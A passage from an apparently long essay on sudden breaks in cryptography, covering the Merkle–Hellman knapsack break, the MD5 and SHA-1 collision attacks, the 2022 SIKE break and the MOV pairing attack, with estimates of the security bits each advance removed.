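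Specialists were less surprised than these numbers suggest. According to Odlyzko, experts had been suspicious of knapsacks from the start, and cryptanalysts broke several other knapsack schemes in the late 1970s. One worry was that the Merkle–Hellman scheme is linear, so whether the encrypted sum is odd or even reveals one bit of information about the message, though nobody ever found a use for that bit. In 1979, Gilles Brassard proved a result implying that breaking the scheme is probably easier than solving subset sum in general. Kolata mentions persistent rumours that the US National Security Agency had never trusted knapsack codes, and an informed source's claim that AT&T had dropped plans to use one on the agency's advice.

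Three months after the scheme appeared in print, *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (Shamir and Zippel, 1978) described a partial attack, which breaks the scheme if the attacker knows the modulus. Dividing one public number by another cancels the secret multiplier and leaves the ratio of two secret numbers, and the two smallest secret numbers are small enough to recover from their ratio. Shamir and Zippel used only those two numbers and warned that it seemed dangerous to assume nobody could use three or more. The 1982 attack used more than two and did not need the modulus.

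Other evidence at the time suggested that the scheme might be secure. Around 1980 Shamir argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor is as hard as solving general knapsack problems. Hellman told Kolata that his group had looked at approaches similar to Shamir's and could not get them to work. An observer in 1981 therefore had good reason to distrust the scheme but could not tell whether it would last one more year or twenty.

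Shamir found the solution on 20 April 1982 after years of trying, and collected the $100 that Merkle had offered in 1976 to anyone who broke the code. Odlyzko credits R. Eier and H. Lagger, along with a group led by Yvo Desmedt, with many of the crucial observations. Eier and Lagger presented theirs at a workshop in Germany that ended on 2 April, eighteen days before Shamir's discovery, so someone else would probably have broken the scheme soon if Shamir had not.

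## The MD5 and SHA-1 collisions

Cryptanalysts broke the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 while much of the internet depended on them. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, designed MD5 in 1991, and it became the hash function usually used with RSA in digital signatures. SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995. Signing software normally signs a file's short hash value instead of the whole file. Anyone who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash value can therefore ask for a signature on the harmless file and attach it to the harmful one.

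### The birthday bound

Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hash values. An attacker who knows of no weakness in the function can hash random files until two values match. This takes far fewer attempts than most people expect, because any two of the values can match. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Similarly, k hash values form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ if the values are n bits long. A match becomes likely when k reaches about 2^(n/2). The average number of attempts needed is √(π/2) · 2^(n/2), or about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017, *The first collision for full SHA-1*).

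A hash function can't have more bits of security against collisions than half the length of its output, a limit cryptographers call the birthday bound. MD5 values have 128 bits and SHA-1 values have 160, so a generic search for a collision takes about 2⁶⁴ computations for MD5 and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1.

The search can use less than 2⁶⁴ units of memory. The attacker feeds each hash value back in as the next input, which produces a long trail, and stores only the values with a recognisable pattern, such as a run of zeros. If two trails reach the same value, they are identical from then on and lead to the same stored value. The attacker then retraces both trails to find the two inputs that hash to the first value they share.

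### How attackers make differences cancel

MD5 processes a file in 512-bit blocks. It keeps a 128-bit state, which always starts at the same public value, and a compression function mixes each block into the state in 64 steps. The state after the last block is the hash value. SHA-1 works in much the same way, with a 160-bit state and 80 steps. In a differential attack, the attacker runs two messages through the function side by side and tries to make the difference between the two states end at zero.

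The attacker first decides which bits of the two messages will differ. In the 2004 attack on MD5, the messages differ in only three of the sixteen 32-bit words in each block. Attacks on SHA-1 use local collisions. The attacker flips one message bit, which disturbs the state, then flips other bits over the next five steps to cancel the disturbance before it spreads. This is hard because SHA-1 expands the sixteen words of a block into eighty, one for each step, so flipping a bit for one step also flips bits in others.

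Next the attacker needs a differential path, which lists how the two states should differ after every step. Whether two messages follow the path depends on individual bits. For example, the first 16 steps of MD5 and the first 20 of SHA-1 combine three bits x, y and z by taking y if x is 1 and z if x is 0. If only y differs between the two messages, the difference survives only if x is 1. The number of bits that an addition changes also depends on the starting value. Adding 1 to 6 changes one bit (0110 to 0111), but adding 1 to 7 changes four (0111 to 1000). A path therefore comes with a long list of conditions on single bits, and random messages meet each one about half the time. If a path had 100 conditions and the attacker left them all to chance, a birthday search would be much faster.

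However, the attacker can choose the messages. Each of the first 16 steps uses a new message word, so the attacker can pick the state a step should produce and solve for the word that produces it. This satisfies the conditions in those steps with very little computation. After step 16 there are no new words, but the attacker can look for small changes to the message that keep the conditions satisfied through several more steps. Ten such changes, tried in every combination, turn one partial solution into about a thousand.

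The remaining steps are left to chance. In the 2017 attack on SHA-1, a partial solution that reached roughly step 33 had a 2^−48.7 chance of becoming a collision. A test graphics card produced 58,100 of these partial solutions a second, and could have done 2^31.8 ordinary SHA-1 computations in the same time. Each partial solution therefore took about as much work as 2^16 SHA-1 computations, and the expected work for a collision was 2^16 × 2^48.7, or about 2^64.7, SHA-1 computations.

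The attacks on both functions use two pairs of blocks. The first pair leaves a small, known difference between the states, and the second pair cancels it. Once the states agree, the attacker can add the same text to the end of both messages and their hash values will still match.

### MD5

Warnings about MD5 came early. ECRYPT's *MD5*, a list of published attacks, includes a 1992 differential analysis by Thomas Berson. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found two different starting states that produce the same result when the compression function processes the same block. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found two different blocks that collide from the same starting state. But both attacks required the attacker to choose the starting state, which the MD5 standard fixes. Neither produced a collision for MD5 itself or reduced the computation needed to find one.

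In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang presented two 128-byte messages with the same MD5 value. MD5CRK, a project that had been attempting the birthday search, stopped. *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005) reported that Wang's team needed an hour on an IBM P690 supercomputer. That model had at most 32 processors, and if each could do a few million MD5 computations a second, the attack took no more than about 2³⁹ computations. MD5 had therefore lost at least 25 of its 64 bits of collision resistance.

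By March 2005 Vlastimil Klima, who had been trying to reconstruct the team's method, could find a collision in eight hours on a 1.6 GHz laptop. In 2009 *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, reduced the number of computations needed to about 2¹⁶. By then Stevens and colleagues could find a collision in less than a second on one core of a PC.

The early collisions were hard to exploit because the two messages had to be identical apart from a short stretch of random-looking data. In 2006 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger devised a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with any two texts and appends different data to each so that the hash values match. A birthday search first finds endings for the two texts that leave a manageable difference between the hash function's internal states, and a series of differential attacks then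 removes that difference piece by piece.

Certificates were an obvious target. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates linking a website's name to its public key, and browsers accept any certificate that a trusted authority has signed. With a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker could get a signature on an ordinary certificate and transfer it to a forged one. To do this, the attacker had to predict the serial number and validity period that the authority would insert. The collision data also had to fit inside the public key, which required an 8,192-bit key, and authorities did not necessarily accept keys above 2,048 bits. Some authorities kept using MD5 because they thought these obstacles were too high, and others because they did not know about the danger.

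In 2008 Stevens, Alexander Sotirov and five colleagues overcame both obstacles. They found a commercial certificate authority whose serial numbers they could predict often enough, and a new family of differential paths let them use three collision blocks instead of about eleven. The computation took about 2⁴⁹ steps, or less than a day on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles. After a moderate number of attempts, they obtained a certificate that made them a certificate authority themselves, so they could have impersonated any secure website. They made the certificate harmless by giving it an expiry date in 2004. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) announced the result on 30 December, and Verisign, Microsoft and Mozilla responded the next day.

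In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid signature. Its makers had obtained the signature with a chosen-prefix collision on MD5. They used a Microsoft licensing service that still signed with MD5 because Microsoft had overlooked the service when moving to newer hash functions.

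The attack matched no published method. In 2012 the Dutch research institute CWI quoted Stevens as saying that its design had "required world-class cryptanalysis". *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, a later study by Fillinger and Stevens, gave a less favourable assessment. It reconstructed much of the attack from the one surviving certificate and estimated that it took about 2^49.3 computations, or 40,000 core-hours per attempt. A published method would have needed about 2^44.6 computations. So Flame's makers developed their own attack in secret, but there is no evidence that they were ahead of academic researchers.

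### SHA-1

Wang's team turned to SHA-1 in 2005. Until then, cryptanalysts had simplified the analysis by treating every operation as if it were XOR, which adds bits without carrying. But under that simplification, the paths that required the least computation were often impossible in the first 20 steps. Wang's team dropped the simplification for the first 10 to 15 steps, which let them connect almost any starting difference to a path that required little computation in the remaining steps. Their attack needed about 2⁶⁹ computations instead of 2⁸⁰, which counted as a break but was still too many for anyone to run.

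The US standards agency NIST had published an earlier version of SHA-1, now called SHA-0, which lacks one rotation in the step that expands the message words. The best collision attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^33.6 computations. The best attacks on MD5, SHA-0 and SHA-1 all derive from the same work by Wang's team, yet by 2017 MD5 had lost 48 of its 64 bits of collision security and SHA-0 about 46 of its 80, while SHA-1 had lost only about 19 of its 80. The damage a new idea does can therefore depend on a small detail of the design.

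For several years after 2005, researchers attacked versions of SHA-1 with fewer steps. They found collisions for 64 steps using 2³⁵ computations, then for 70 steps using 2⁴⁴, 73 steps using 2^50.7 and, by 2011, 75 steps using 2^57.7. In 2013 Stevens published an attack on all 80 steps that would take an estimated 2⁶¹ computations. Two years later Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, found a collision for the full compression function in the setting where the attacker can choose the starting state. The computation took ten days on 64 graphics cards. In his talk *Recent advances on SHA-1 collision attacks*, Karpman (2017) stressed that this was not just their earlier 76-step attack with more computing power.

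In February 2017 a team from CWI and Google produced the first public collision for SHA-1, two PDF files that show different pictures. It took about 2^63.1 computations, using 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time. Renting graphics cards for the more expensive second stage would have cost about $560,000 at Amazon's normal price, or $110,000 for an attacker who waited for cheap spare capacity.

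That result surprised few specialists. In 2012 the security expert Bruce Schneier had used the 2⁶¹ estimate and the falling price of computing to predict that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. From 2005 to 2017, better attacks cut the work by about six bits, or a factor of about 64. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by the same factor over that period, so mathematics and cheaper machines contributed about equally.

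Chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1 followed soon afterwards. *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions Application to Full SHA-1* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2019) reduced the estimated complexity from 2^77.1 to between 2^66.9 and 2^69.4. By January 2020, Leurent and Peyrin had reduced this to 2^63.4 and carried out the attack. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reports that it ran for two months on 900 rented graphics cards. They paid $75,000, but estimated that $45,000 would be enough at normal prices and without the time lost on preparation. An ordinary SHA-1 collision would cost $11,000.

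Researchers used a SHA-1 collision to attack PGP, an email encryption system whose users vouch for each other by signing each other's keys. They made two keys with the same SHA-1 value, one in the attacker's name and one in the victim's. If someone signed the attacker's key, the attacker could move the signature to the key in the victim's name.

### Jumps and erosion

The table shows the bits of security left after each advance, counted in hash computations.

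| Year | MD5, ordinary collision | MD5, chosen-prefix | SHA-1, ordinary collision | SHA-1, chosen-prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 64 | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| 2004 | 39 or less | | | |
| 2005 | | | 69 | |
| 2008 | | 49 | | |
| 2009 | 16 | 39 | | |
| 2013 | | | 61 | 77.1 |
| 2017 | | | 63.1 (carried out) | |
| 2019 | | | | 66.9–69.4 |
| 2020 | | | 61.2 | 63.4 (carried out) |

The 2013 and 2020 figures for ordinary SHA-1 collisions are both about 61, but they measure work in different units. The 2013 figure is for ordinary processors, while Leurent and Peyrin's 2020 figure is for graphics cards. On those graphics cards, the figure for the 2013 attack would be 64.7, so Leurent and Peyrin had gained about 3.5 bits. Their figures predate the recent use of AI models to improve such attacks.

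Wang's attack on MD5 was clearly a jump. It cut the work of finding a collision by at least 25 bits, or a factor of 2^25. Hardware improvements would take 50 years to match that if the cost of computation halved every two years. The attack brought the first MD5 collision forward by only roughly 13 years, because an organisation with Google's resources could have found one by brute force around 2017. A birthday search on MD5 takes about as many computations as the SHA-1 collision found that year. The attack also let anyone with a laptop find collisions.

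The work needed to find an MD5 collision then fell by another 23 bits in about five years through a series of smaller improvements. That is between four and five bits a year, around nine times the pace of hardware. Most of this made little practical difference, because an attack that takes an hour is already practical. The most harmful advance of the period was the chosen-prefix collision, which took more computation than an ordinary collision but was more useful to an attacker. It would not appear as progress in a list that recorded only the computation each attack required.

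For SHA-1, the 2005 attack was a smaller jump of 11 bits, equal to 22 years of hardware progress. After that the attacks improved gradually, by about one bit a year until 2013 and about half a bit a year until 2020. The 2019 advance on chosen-prefix collisions is harder to classify. The previous attack had removed only 2.9 bits in the 18 years after SHA-1 became a standard, and the 2019 attack removed between 7.7 and 10.2. AI Impacts' method would put the discontinuity at about 40 to 60 years, but two earlier data points hardly make a trend to measure it against. Since ordinary collisions already took much less computation, there was also good reason to expect the gap to narrow.

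AI Impacts' measure is undefined for the 2004 attack on MD5, as it was for the knapsack break, because no earlier attack had reduced the computation needed for a full collision. A graph of MD5's security in bits would have been flat until Wang's announcement. Yet partial attacks eight and eleven years earlier had shown that the compression function was weak. This gave designers a reason to stop using MD5, but no way to predict when a full collision would be found. SHA-1's users had a much better warning, because an estimate of the computation needed for a collision was published twelve years before anyone could carry one out, and it fell steadily over that time.

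### What survived, and how long users took to leave

The collision attacks did not destroy preimage resistance, the property that nobody can start from a given hash value and find a file that produces it. These differential attacks depend on choosing both messages, and someone trying to match an existing hash value has no control over the first. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki found a preimage attack on MD5, but it only reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²³. Collisions also don't help a thief who steals a list of hashed passwords, though guessing common passwords still works.

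An honest document signed with MD5 before 2004 did not become forgeable when collisions were found, because a forger has to prepare both files before the signer sees either. Microsoft's software could safely keep accepting old MD5 signatures as long as nobody issued new ones. Flame worked because one forgotten service was still issuing MD5 signatures, and every version of Windows trusted them.

Users took years to stop using MD5 and SHA-1. Microsoft told certificate authorities to drop MD5 in 2009, five years after the first collision, and the industry adopted its own rule against it in 2011. In January 2017 Oracle was still telling Java developers to stop signing their programs with MD5.

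NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. In 2015 browser makers and certificate authorities were considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. Its sponsors withdrew it soon after Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. Leurent and Peyrin blame the slow move away from SHA-1 on the cost of switching, the difficulty of exploiting ordinary collisions, and the decade that passed without an actual collision. In 2020 they still found SHA-1 in the version-control system Git and in signatures for internet domain names. It was also the default for certifying identities in the older branch of GnuPG, a widely used version of PGP.

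## The 2022 break of SIKE

On 30 July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, mathematicians at KU Leuven, published a program that recovers a SIKE key in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) was a candidate in NIST's search for public-key methods that could withstand quantum computers, and its keys were unusually small. NIST had advanced it to a fourth round of study on 5 July. SHA-1's users had twelve years of published estimates to go by, but the best known attack on SIKE's settings took as many steps in early July 2022 as it had in 2011, when the underlying key exchange appeared.

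### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that acts as zero. The line through two points meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that third point in the x-axis gives their sum. Cryptographers apply the same formulas to coordinates from a finite number system, so each curve has finitely many points.

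An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this addition, so the image of P + Q is the image of P plus the image of Q. For example, the map

(x, y) → (x + 1/x, y/x² − y)

takes points on y² = x³ + x to points on y² = x³ − 4x. It sends two points to zero, namely (0, 0) and zero itself. The points that an isogeny sends to zero form its kernel, and for the isogenies that SIKE's users compute, the size of the kernel is the degree. This example has degree 2. Anyone who knows the kernel can work out the isogeny, and the calculation is fast if the degree is small. Applying one isogeny after another multiplies their degrees, so an isogeny of degree 2²¹⁶ can consist of 216 easy steps.

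SIKE uses a family of curves called supersingular. For a large prime p, the family has about p/12 members, and almost every member has three isogenies of degree 2 and four of degree 3 that lead to other members. After fairly few random steps along these isogenies, a path can end almost anywhere in the family. The isogeny problem is to find an isogeny between two given curves, and it seems hard even for a quantum computer.

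### The key exchange

SIKE is an adaptation of SIDH (Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman), which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve E₀. Alice takes a secret path of a steps of degree 2, and Bob takes one of b steps of degree 3. The prime is p = 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ − 1. In SIKEp434, the smallest version, a is 216, b is 137 and p has 434 bits. A much smaller example is p = 863, which is 2⁵ × 3³ − 1 and has 73 supersingular curves.

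To reach a shared secret, Alice has to repeat her path from the curve where Bob's path ended, but she can't tell from that curve alone which steps correspond to her own. Bob can't publish his isogeny, because that would reveal its kernel. SIDH solves this problem with torsion points. The N-torsion points of a curve are those that give zero when multiplied by N. There are N² of them here, and two suitable ones generate the rest.

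1. Everyone knows E₀, two points P_A and Q_A that generate its 2ᵃ-torsion, and two points P_B and Q_B that generate its 3ᵇ-torsion.
2. Bob picks a secret number k below 3ᵇ. The multiples of P_B + kQ_B are the kernel of his secret isogeny φ, which leads from E₀ to a curve E_B. The base-3 digits of k determine his steps.
3. Bob publishes E_B, φ(P_A) and φ(Q_A).
4. Alice, whose secret number is s, computes φ(P_A) + sφ(Q_A). This equals φ(P_A + sQ_A), so she has moved her own kernel to E_B and can continue from there.
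5. Bob does the same with the curve and points that Alice publishes. They arrive at the same curve, apart from the choice of coordinates, and use a number that doesn't depend on the coordinates as their shared secret.

Step 3 gives an eavesdropper extra information. Since P_A and Q_A generate all of the 2ᵃ-torsion, their published images reveal where φ sends every point in it. Breaking SIDH could therefore be easier than solving the isogeny problem.

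The best earlier attack did not use these points. Bob has 3ᵇ possible paths, which is about √p. An attacker can list all the half-length paths from E₀ and all those from E_B, then look for a curve that appears on both lists. This takes about p^(1/4) steps, or 2¹⁰⁸ for SIKEp434, and the simplest version needs a similar amount of storage. A quantum computer would need about p^(1/6) steps, or 2⁷².

### Gluing two curves together

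An isogeny of degree 2ᵃ sends only 2ᵃ-torsion points to zero. If Bob's isogeny φ had that degree, the published points would reveal its kernel. But its degree is 3ᵇ, so its kernel lies in the 3ᵇ-torsion, about which Bob publishes nothing. Applying φ and a second isogeny one after the other doesn't help, because their degrees multiply and no multiple of 3ᵇ is a power of 2. In two dimensions, however, isogenies can be combined so that their degrees add.

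The pairs (P, Q), with P on one curve and Q on another, form a surface that has its own addition. Most surfaces with a suitable addition do not split into two curves in this way. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, counts about p³/2880 surfaces in the relevant family that don't split and about p²/288 that do. A surface picked at random from this family therefore splits with probability about 10/p.

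In 1997, 25 years before the attack, Ernst Kani proved a theorem about when an isogeny leads from one split surface to another. Suppose there are two routes from a curve C to E_B, one through E₀ and one through a fourth curve F, and both have the same overall effect:

C → E₀ → E_B (first γ, then φ)

C → F → E_B (first φ′, then γ′)

Let γ and γ′ have degree c, let φ and φ′ have degree d, and let c and d have no common factor. Write N = c + d. Then the map

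Φ(P, Q) = (γ(P) − φ*(Q), φ′(P) + γ′*(Q))

is an isogeny from the surface C × E_B to the surface E₀ × F. Its kernel consists of the N² pairs (dP, φ(γ(P))), where P is any N-torsion point of C. The stars mark dual isogenies, which lead back the other way. For example, applying φ and then φ* multiplies every point by d. Kani also proved a converse. Pairing off the N-torsion points of two curves can define an isogeny from their product, and that isogeny ends in another product only if the pairing comes from a square of this kind.

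If d is 3ᵇ and the attacker chooses c = 2ᵃ − 3ᵇ, then N is 2ᵃ, and the kernel of Φ depends only on how φ maps the 2ᵃ-torsion points. Bob has published this information, so the attacker can compute Φ without knowing φ.

### Guessing Bob's path one step at a time

Castryck and Decru used the theorem to test guesses about the path:

1. Guess Bob's first step, which leads from E₀ to some curve E₁. If the guess is right, the rest of his path has degree 3ᵇ⁻¹.
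2. Construct an isogeny of degree c = 2ᵃ − 3ᵇ⁻¹ between E₁ and a new curve C.
3. Glue C and E_B into one surface by pairing their 2ᵃ-torsion points as the published images require, then follow the resulting chain of a two-dimensional steps.
4. Check whether the last surface splits into two curves. The check is a single 3 × 3 determinant, which is zero if the surface splits.

Kani's theorem guarantees a split if the guess is right, while after a wrong guess the last surface should behave like a random one and almost certainly won't split. Castryck and Decru did not prove the claim about wrong guesses, but the attack worked in practice. Once a guess passes, the attacker moves on to the next step. Trying every key would mean testing 3¹³⁷ paths, whereas Sutherland estimates that the step-by-step method needs about 9b/4 chains, or roughly 300 for SIKEp434.

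The second item on the list is the difficult one, because c usually has a large prime factor and isogenies of large prime degree take too long to compute. But SIKE used a special starting curve. On y² = x³ + x, the map ι that takes (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i² = −1, sends the curve to itself. Applying ι twice turns every point into its negative, so ι behaves like a square root of −1, and the map that takes P to uP + vι(P) has degree u² + v². Later versions of SIKE started from y² = x³ + 6x² + x, where the same method gives degrees of the form u² + 4v². The attacker can carry such a map along the guessed part of the path to E₁.

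Not every c has this form. In the example with p = 863, Bob takes three steps. If the attacker guesses one, a path of degree 9 remains, and 32 − 9 = 23 is not of the form u² + 4v². If the attacker guesses two, a path of degree 3 remains, and 32 − 3 = 29, which is 5² + 4 × 1². The attacker therefore has to test the first two steps together, so there are nine candidates instead of three. Sutherland expects most tests at full size to cover two steps, or only one with a small optimisation.

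### Attacks from any starting curve

A user called Doge Protocol announced the paper on NIST's public mailing list in a post titled *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Jao, who had helped design SIKE, replied fourteen minutes later that the result was legitimate. He mentioned that starting from a random curve with no known special maps to itself might repair the scheme, but cautioned that "attacks always get better, never worse".

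Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted a second attack on 8 August. It works from any starting curve if c is a product of small primes, because the attacker can then build the isogeny γ from small steps. Any one value of c is unlikely to be such a product, but the attacker can generate more values by guessing extra steps of the path or multiplying the two degrees by small factors. De Feo suggested a better way to search for these values, which made the attack subexponential. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the later version by Maino, Martindale and colleagues, also avoids most of the guessing. In Kani's formula, the first coordinate of Φ(0, Q) is −φ*(Q), so an attacker who can compute Φ can evaluate φ* directly and recover the whole kernel, often with a single two-dimensional calculation.

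Damien Robert removed the remaining restrictions within two weeks of the first attack. *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (Robert, 2024), the latest version of that paper, replaces the special map ι with simple arithmetic on several copies of the starting curve. On two copies, the map

(P, Q) → (uP + vQ, uQ − vP)

plays the part of an isogeny of degree u² + v². It uses only addition, so it exists whatever the curve is. Some numbers, such as 23, are not the sum of two squares, but every positive whole number is the sum of four (23 = 3² + 3² + 2² + 1²), and a similar formula on four copies covers every c. Four copies of E₀ and four of E_B make an eight-dimensional object, to which Robert applied a generalisation of Kani's theorem.

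This attack takes polynomial time, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions. For SIDH's settings, the number of arithmetic operations grows only in proportion to the length of the key, as it does for Alice and Bob, so longer keys would have hindered the users about as much as the attackers. The constant factor is much larger for the attack, because a point in eight dimensions takes 256 coordinates even in compact form.

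### Timings and bits lost

The third column below gives the times reported in the original paper, all on one core. The last column comes from Castryck and Decru's 2023 slides for the Eurocrypt conference, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. The first two rows are challenge puzzles that Microsoft had published, with a $50,000 prize for the second.

| Version | NIST security level | Time, July 2022 | Time, April 2023 |
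|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 | none | 4 min | 55 s |
| $IKEp217 | none | 6 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

In *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022), a talk to the VaNTAGe mathematics seminar that October, Castryck reported that a new, faster program by Giacomo Pope and others could break SIKEp434 in 22 seconds.

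A core that runs at 2.5 billion cycles a second performs about 2⁴³ cycles in 62 minutes. The earlier attack on SIKEp434 needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, each of which computes half of a secret path and takes far more than one cycle. Even if each step took only one cycle, the loss would be 65 bits. If each took a million cycles (about 2²⁰), the earlier attack would have needed 2¹²⁸ cycles, and the loss would be 85 bits. If computing power doubles every two years, 65 bits equal 130 years of hardware progress and 85 bits equal 170.

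The stronger versions lost more security. Going from SIKEp434 to SIKEp751 would have made the earlier attack about 2⁷⁹ times slower, but it made Castryck and Decru's program only twenty times slower.

### Whether the earlier papers were a trend

Cryptographers had worried about the published points for years. In 2016 Steven Galbraith, Christophe Petit, Barak Shani and Yan Bo Ti found an active attack on people who reuse an SIDH key. The attacker sends the key's owner slightly altered points and learns a little about the key from whether the exchange succeeds. SIKE allowed long-term keys, but it included a check that detects altered messages.

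Petit published the first passive attack based on torsion points in 2017. Like the 2022 attacks, it combines Bob's secret isogeny with a map that the attacker controls, so that the result has degree 2ᵃ. But Petit's combination stays in one dimension and follows Bob's path once in each direction, so Bob's degree enters the sum as a square:

(3ᵇ)² × e + d² = 2ᵃ

Here e and d are numbers that the attacker can choose. The equation has a solution only if 2ᵃ is larger than the square of 3ᵇ, but in SIKE 2ᵃ and 3ᵇ are nearly equal. *Improved torsion point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020), by Victoria de Quehen and six colleagues, including Petit and Martindale, extended the attack to more settings, but not to SIKE's. Kani's theorem removes the obstacle because it uses Bob's path only once, so 2ᵃ only has to exceed 3ᵇ. In SIKEp434, 2ᵃ is slightly smaller than 3ᵇ, but the attacker can reverse that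 by guessing Bob's first step.

The vulnerable settings therefore followed a visible trend, and some people acted on it. Craig Costello argued in 2021 that if the attacks ever reached SIKE, its users could switch to a random starting curve. Jao mentioned the same repair on 30 July, but Robert's attack defeated it. Robert also points out that the eight-dimensional construction can be seen as a higher-dimensional version of Petit's, which makes the 2022 attacks look like a continuation of the earlier work.

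Yet none of these papers reduced the security of SIKE itself by even one bit. A graph of SIKEp434's security would have stayed at 108 bits until the day of the break, so AI Impacts' measure is undefined, as it was for MD5. People who tried to break SIDH had also reported failure. Martindale and Lorenz Panny presented "How to not break SIDH" in 2019, three years before both helped to break it. The torsion-point papers were a good reason to trust SIKE less than schemes that publish no such points, but nothing in them indicated when the break would come, or that SIKE's security would disappear all at once instead of eroding gradually as SHA-1's had.

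The near-simultaneous second attack is weaker evidence than it looks that researchers were independently close to the idea by 2022, because Maino had interned with Castryck and Decru and had worked with them on a related project that used similar ideas. Castryck traced the attack to Decru's two-year-old idea for building a cryptographic tool out of isogenies, and told the seminar that "destruction was never the intention".

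### What survived

The attacks did not solve the isogeny problem. Robert knows of no method, classical or quantum, that finds a path between two general supersingular curves in less than exponential time. According to Maino and colleagues, the attacks also break B-SIDH and Séta, which publish images of points as SIKE does. The attacks do not affect the key exchange CSIDH or the signature scheme SQIsign, which publish no such images.

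Castryck and Decru's method works only if the attacker knows both the degree of the secret isogeny and the images of the torsion points. Designers have tried to repair SIDH by hiding one or the other. M-SIDH, for example, multiplies the published points by a secret number. According to the abstract of Castryck's later talk, *An efficient break of the supersingular isogeny Diffie-Hellman protocol* (Carmin.tv), cryptanalysts have already broken this kind of countermeasure in some special cases.

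Designers now use the technique too. The images of a few points are enough to reconstruct an isogeny everywhere else, so they describe it compactly, even if its degree is a huge prime and computing it step by step would be infeasible. Maino and Andrea Basso used this to design a new key exchange called POKE, which *POKEx* (2026) compares with repaired versions of SIDH.

SQIsign's designers rebuilt their scheme around two-dimensional isogenies. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) reports that signing became roughly twenty times faster from one round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes to the next, and that signatures are only 148 bytes. In May 2026 NIST chose SQIsign as one of nine candidates for the third round.

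## Old mathematics behind new attacks

Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using a theorem by Ernst Kani that was 25 years old at the time and 14 years older than the key exchange it was used to break. Computing power was not an obstacle either, since the hour-long attack would have taken about four days on a processor a hundred times slower.

A latent insight overhang is published mathematics that already makes an attack possible, though nobody has worked out the attack yet. A hardware overhang exists when people own more computing power than their current software can use well, so a better algorithm has a large effect immediately. Anyone can estimate a hardware overhang by counting chips, but nobody can measure a latent insight overhang until someone finds the attack.

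### The pairing attack on supersingular curves

In 1985 Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz independently proposed running Diffie–Hellman on the points of an elliptic curve. The attacker sees a point P and a multiple xP, and has to find x. On most curves the best known method takes about √n steps, where n is the order of P (the number of different multiples it has). This number of steps grows exponentially with the key length, so keys can be short.

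The attack uses the Weil pairing, a function e that takes two points on a curve and returns an element of a finite field. As Lynn explains in *The MOV Attack*, the attacker picks a second point Q that also has order n but is not a multiple of P. The pairing then satisfies:

e(xP, Q) = e(P, Q)ˣ

The attacker can compute both e(P, Q) and e(xP, Q), so finding x becomes an ordinary discrete logarithm problem in the field, which known methods can solve in subexponential time.

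However, the field may be too large to work with. If the curve's coordinates are numbers modulo a prime p, the field has pᵏ elements, where k is the smallest whole number for which n divides pᵏ − 1. On most curves k is so large that nobody could write down an element of the field. But Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008), in *Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, recall that early authors liked y² = x³ − x with a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This curve is supersingular and has p + 1 points, so n divides p + 1. Since p² − 1 equals (p − 1)(p + 1), n also divides p² − 1, and k is at most 2. For p = 19, the curve has 20 points. A point of order 5 gives k = 2, because 5 divides 360 but not 18, and the field has only 361 elements.

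Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone presented the attack in 1991. If p has 256 bits, the √n method takes about 2¹²⁷ steps on this curve. The running-time formula for the number field sieve, without its o(1) term, gives about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 512-bit field, so by present methods the attack removes more than 60 bits of security. It did little harm to elliptic-curve cryptography as a whole, because a random curve has only about a 1/√p chance of being supersingular, and designers could rule out weak curves by checking that k was large.

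### Dating the ingredients

The table dates the main ingredients of three sudden breaks, counting the target itself as an ingredient.

| Target | Ingredient | Year | Attack | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman | Gauss's reduction of two-dimensional lattices | 1801 | 1982 | 181 |
| | The scheme itself | 1978 | 1982 | 4 |
| | Lenstra's integer-programming algorithm | 1981 | 1982 | 1 |
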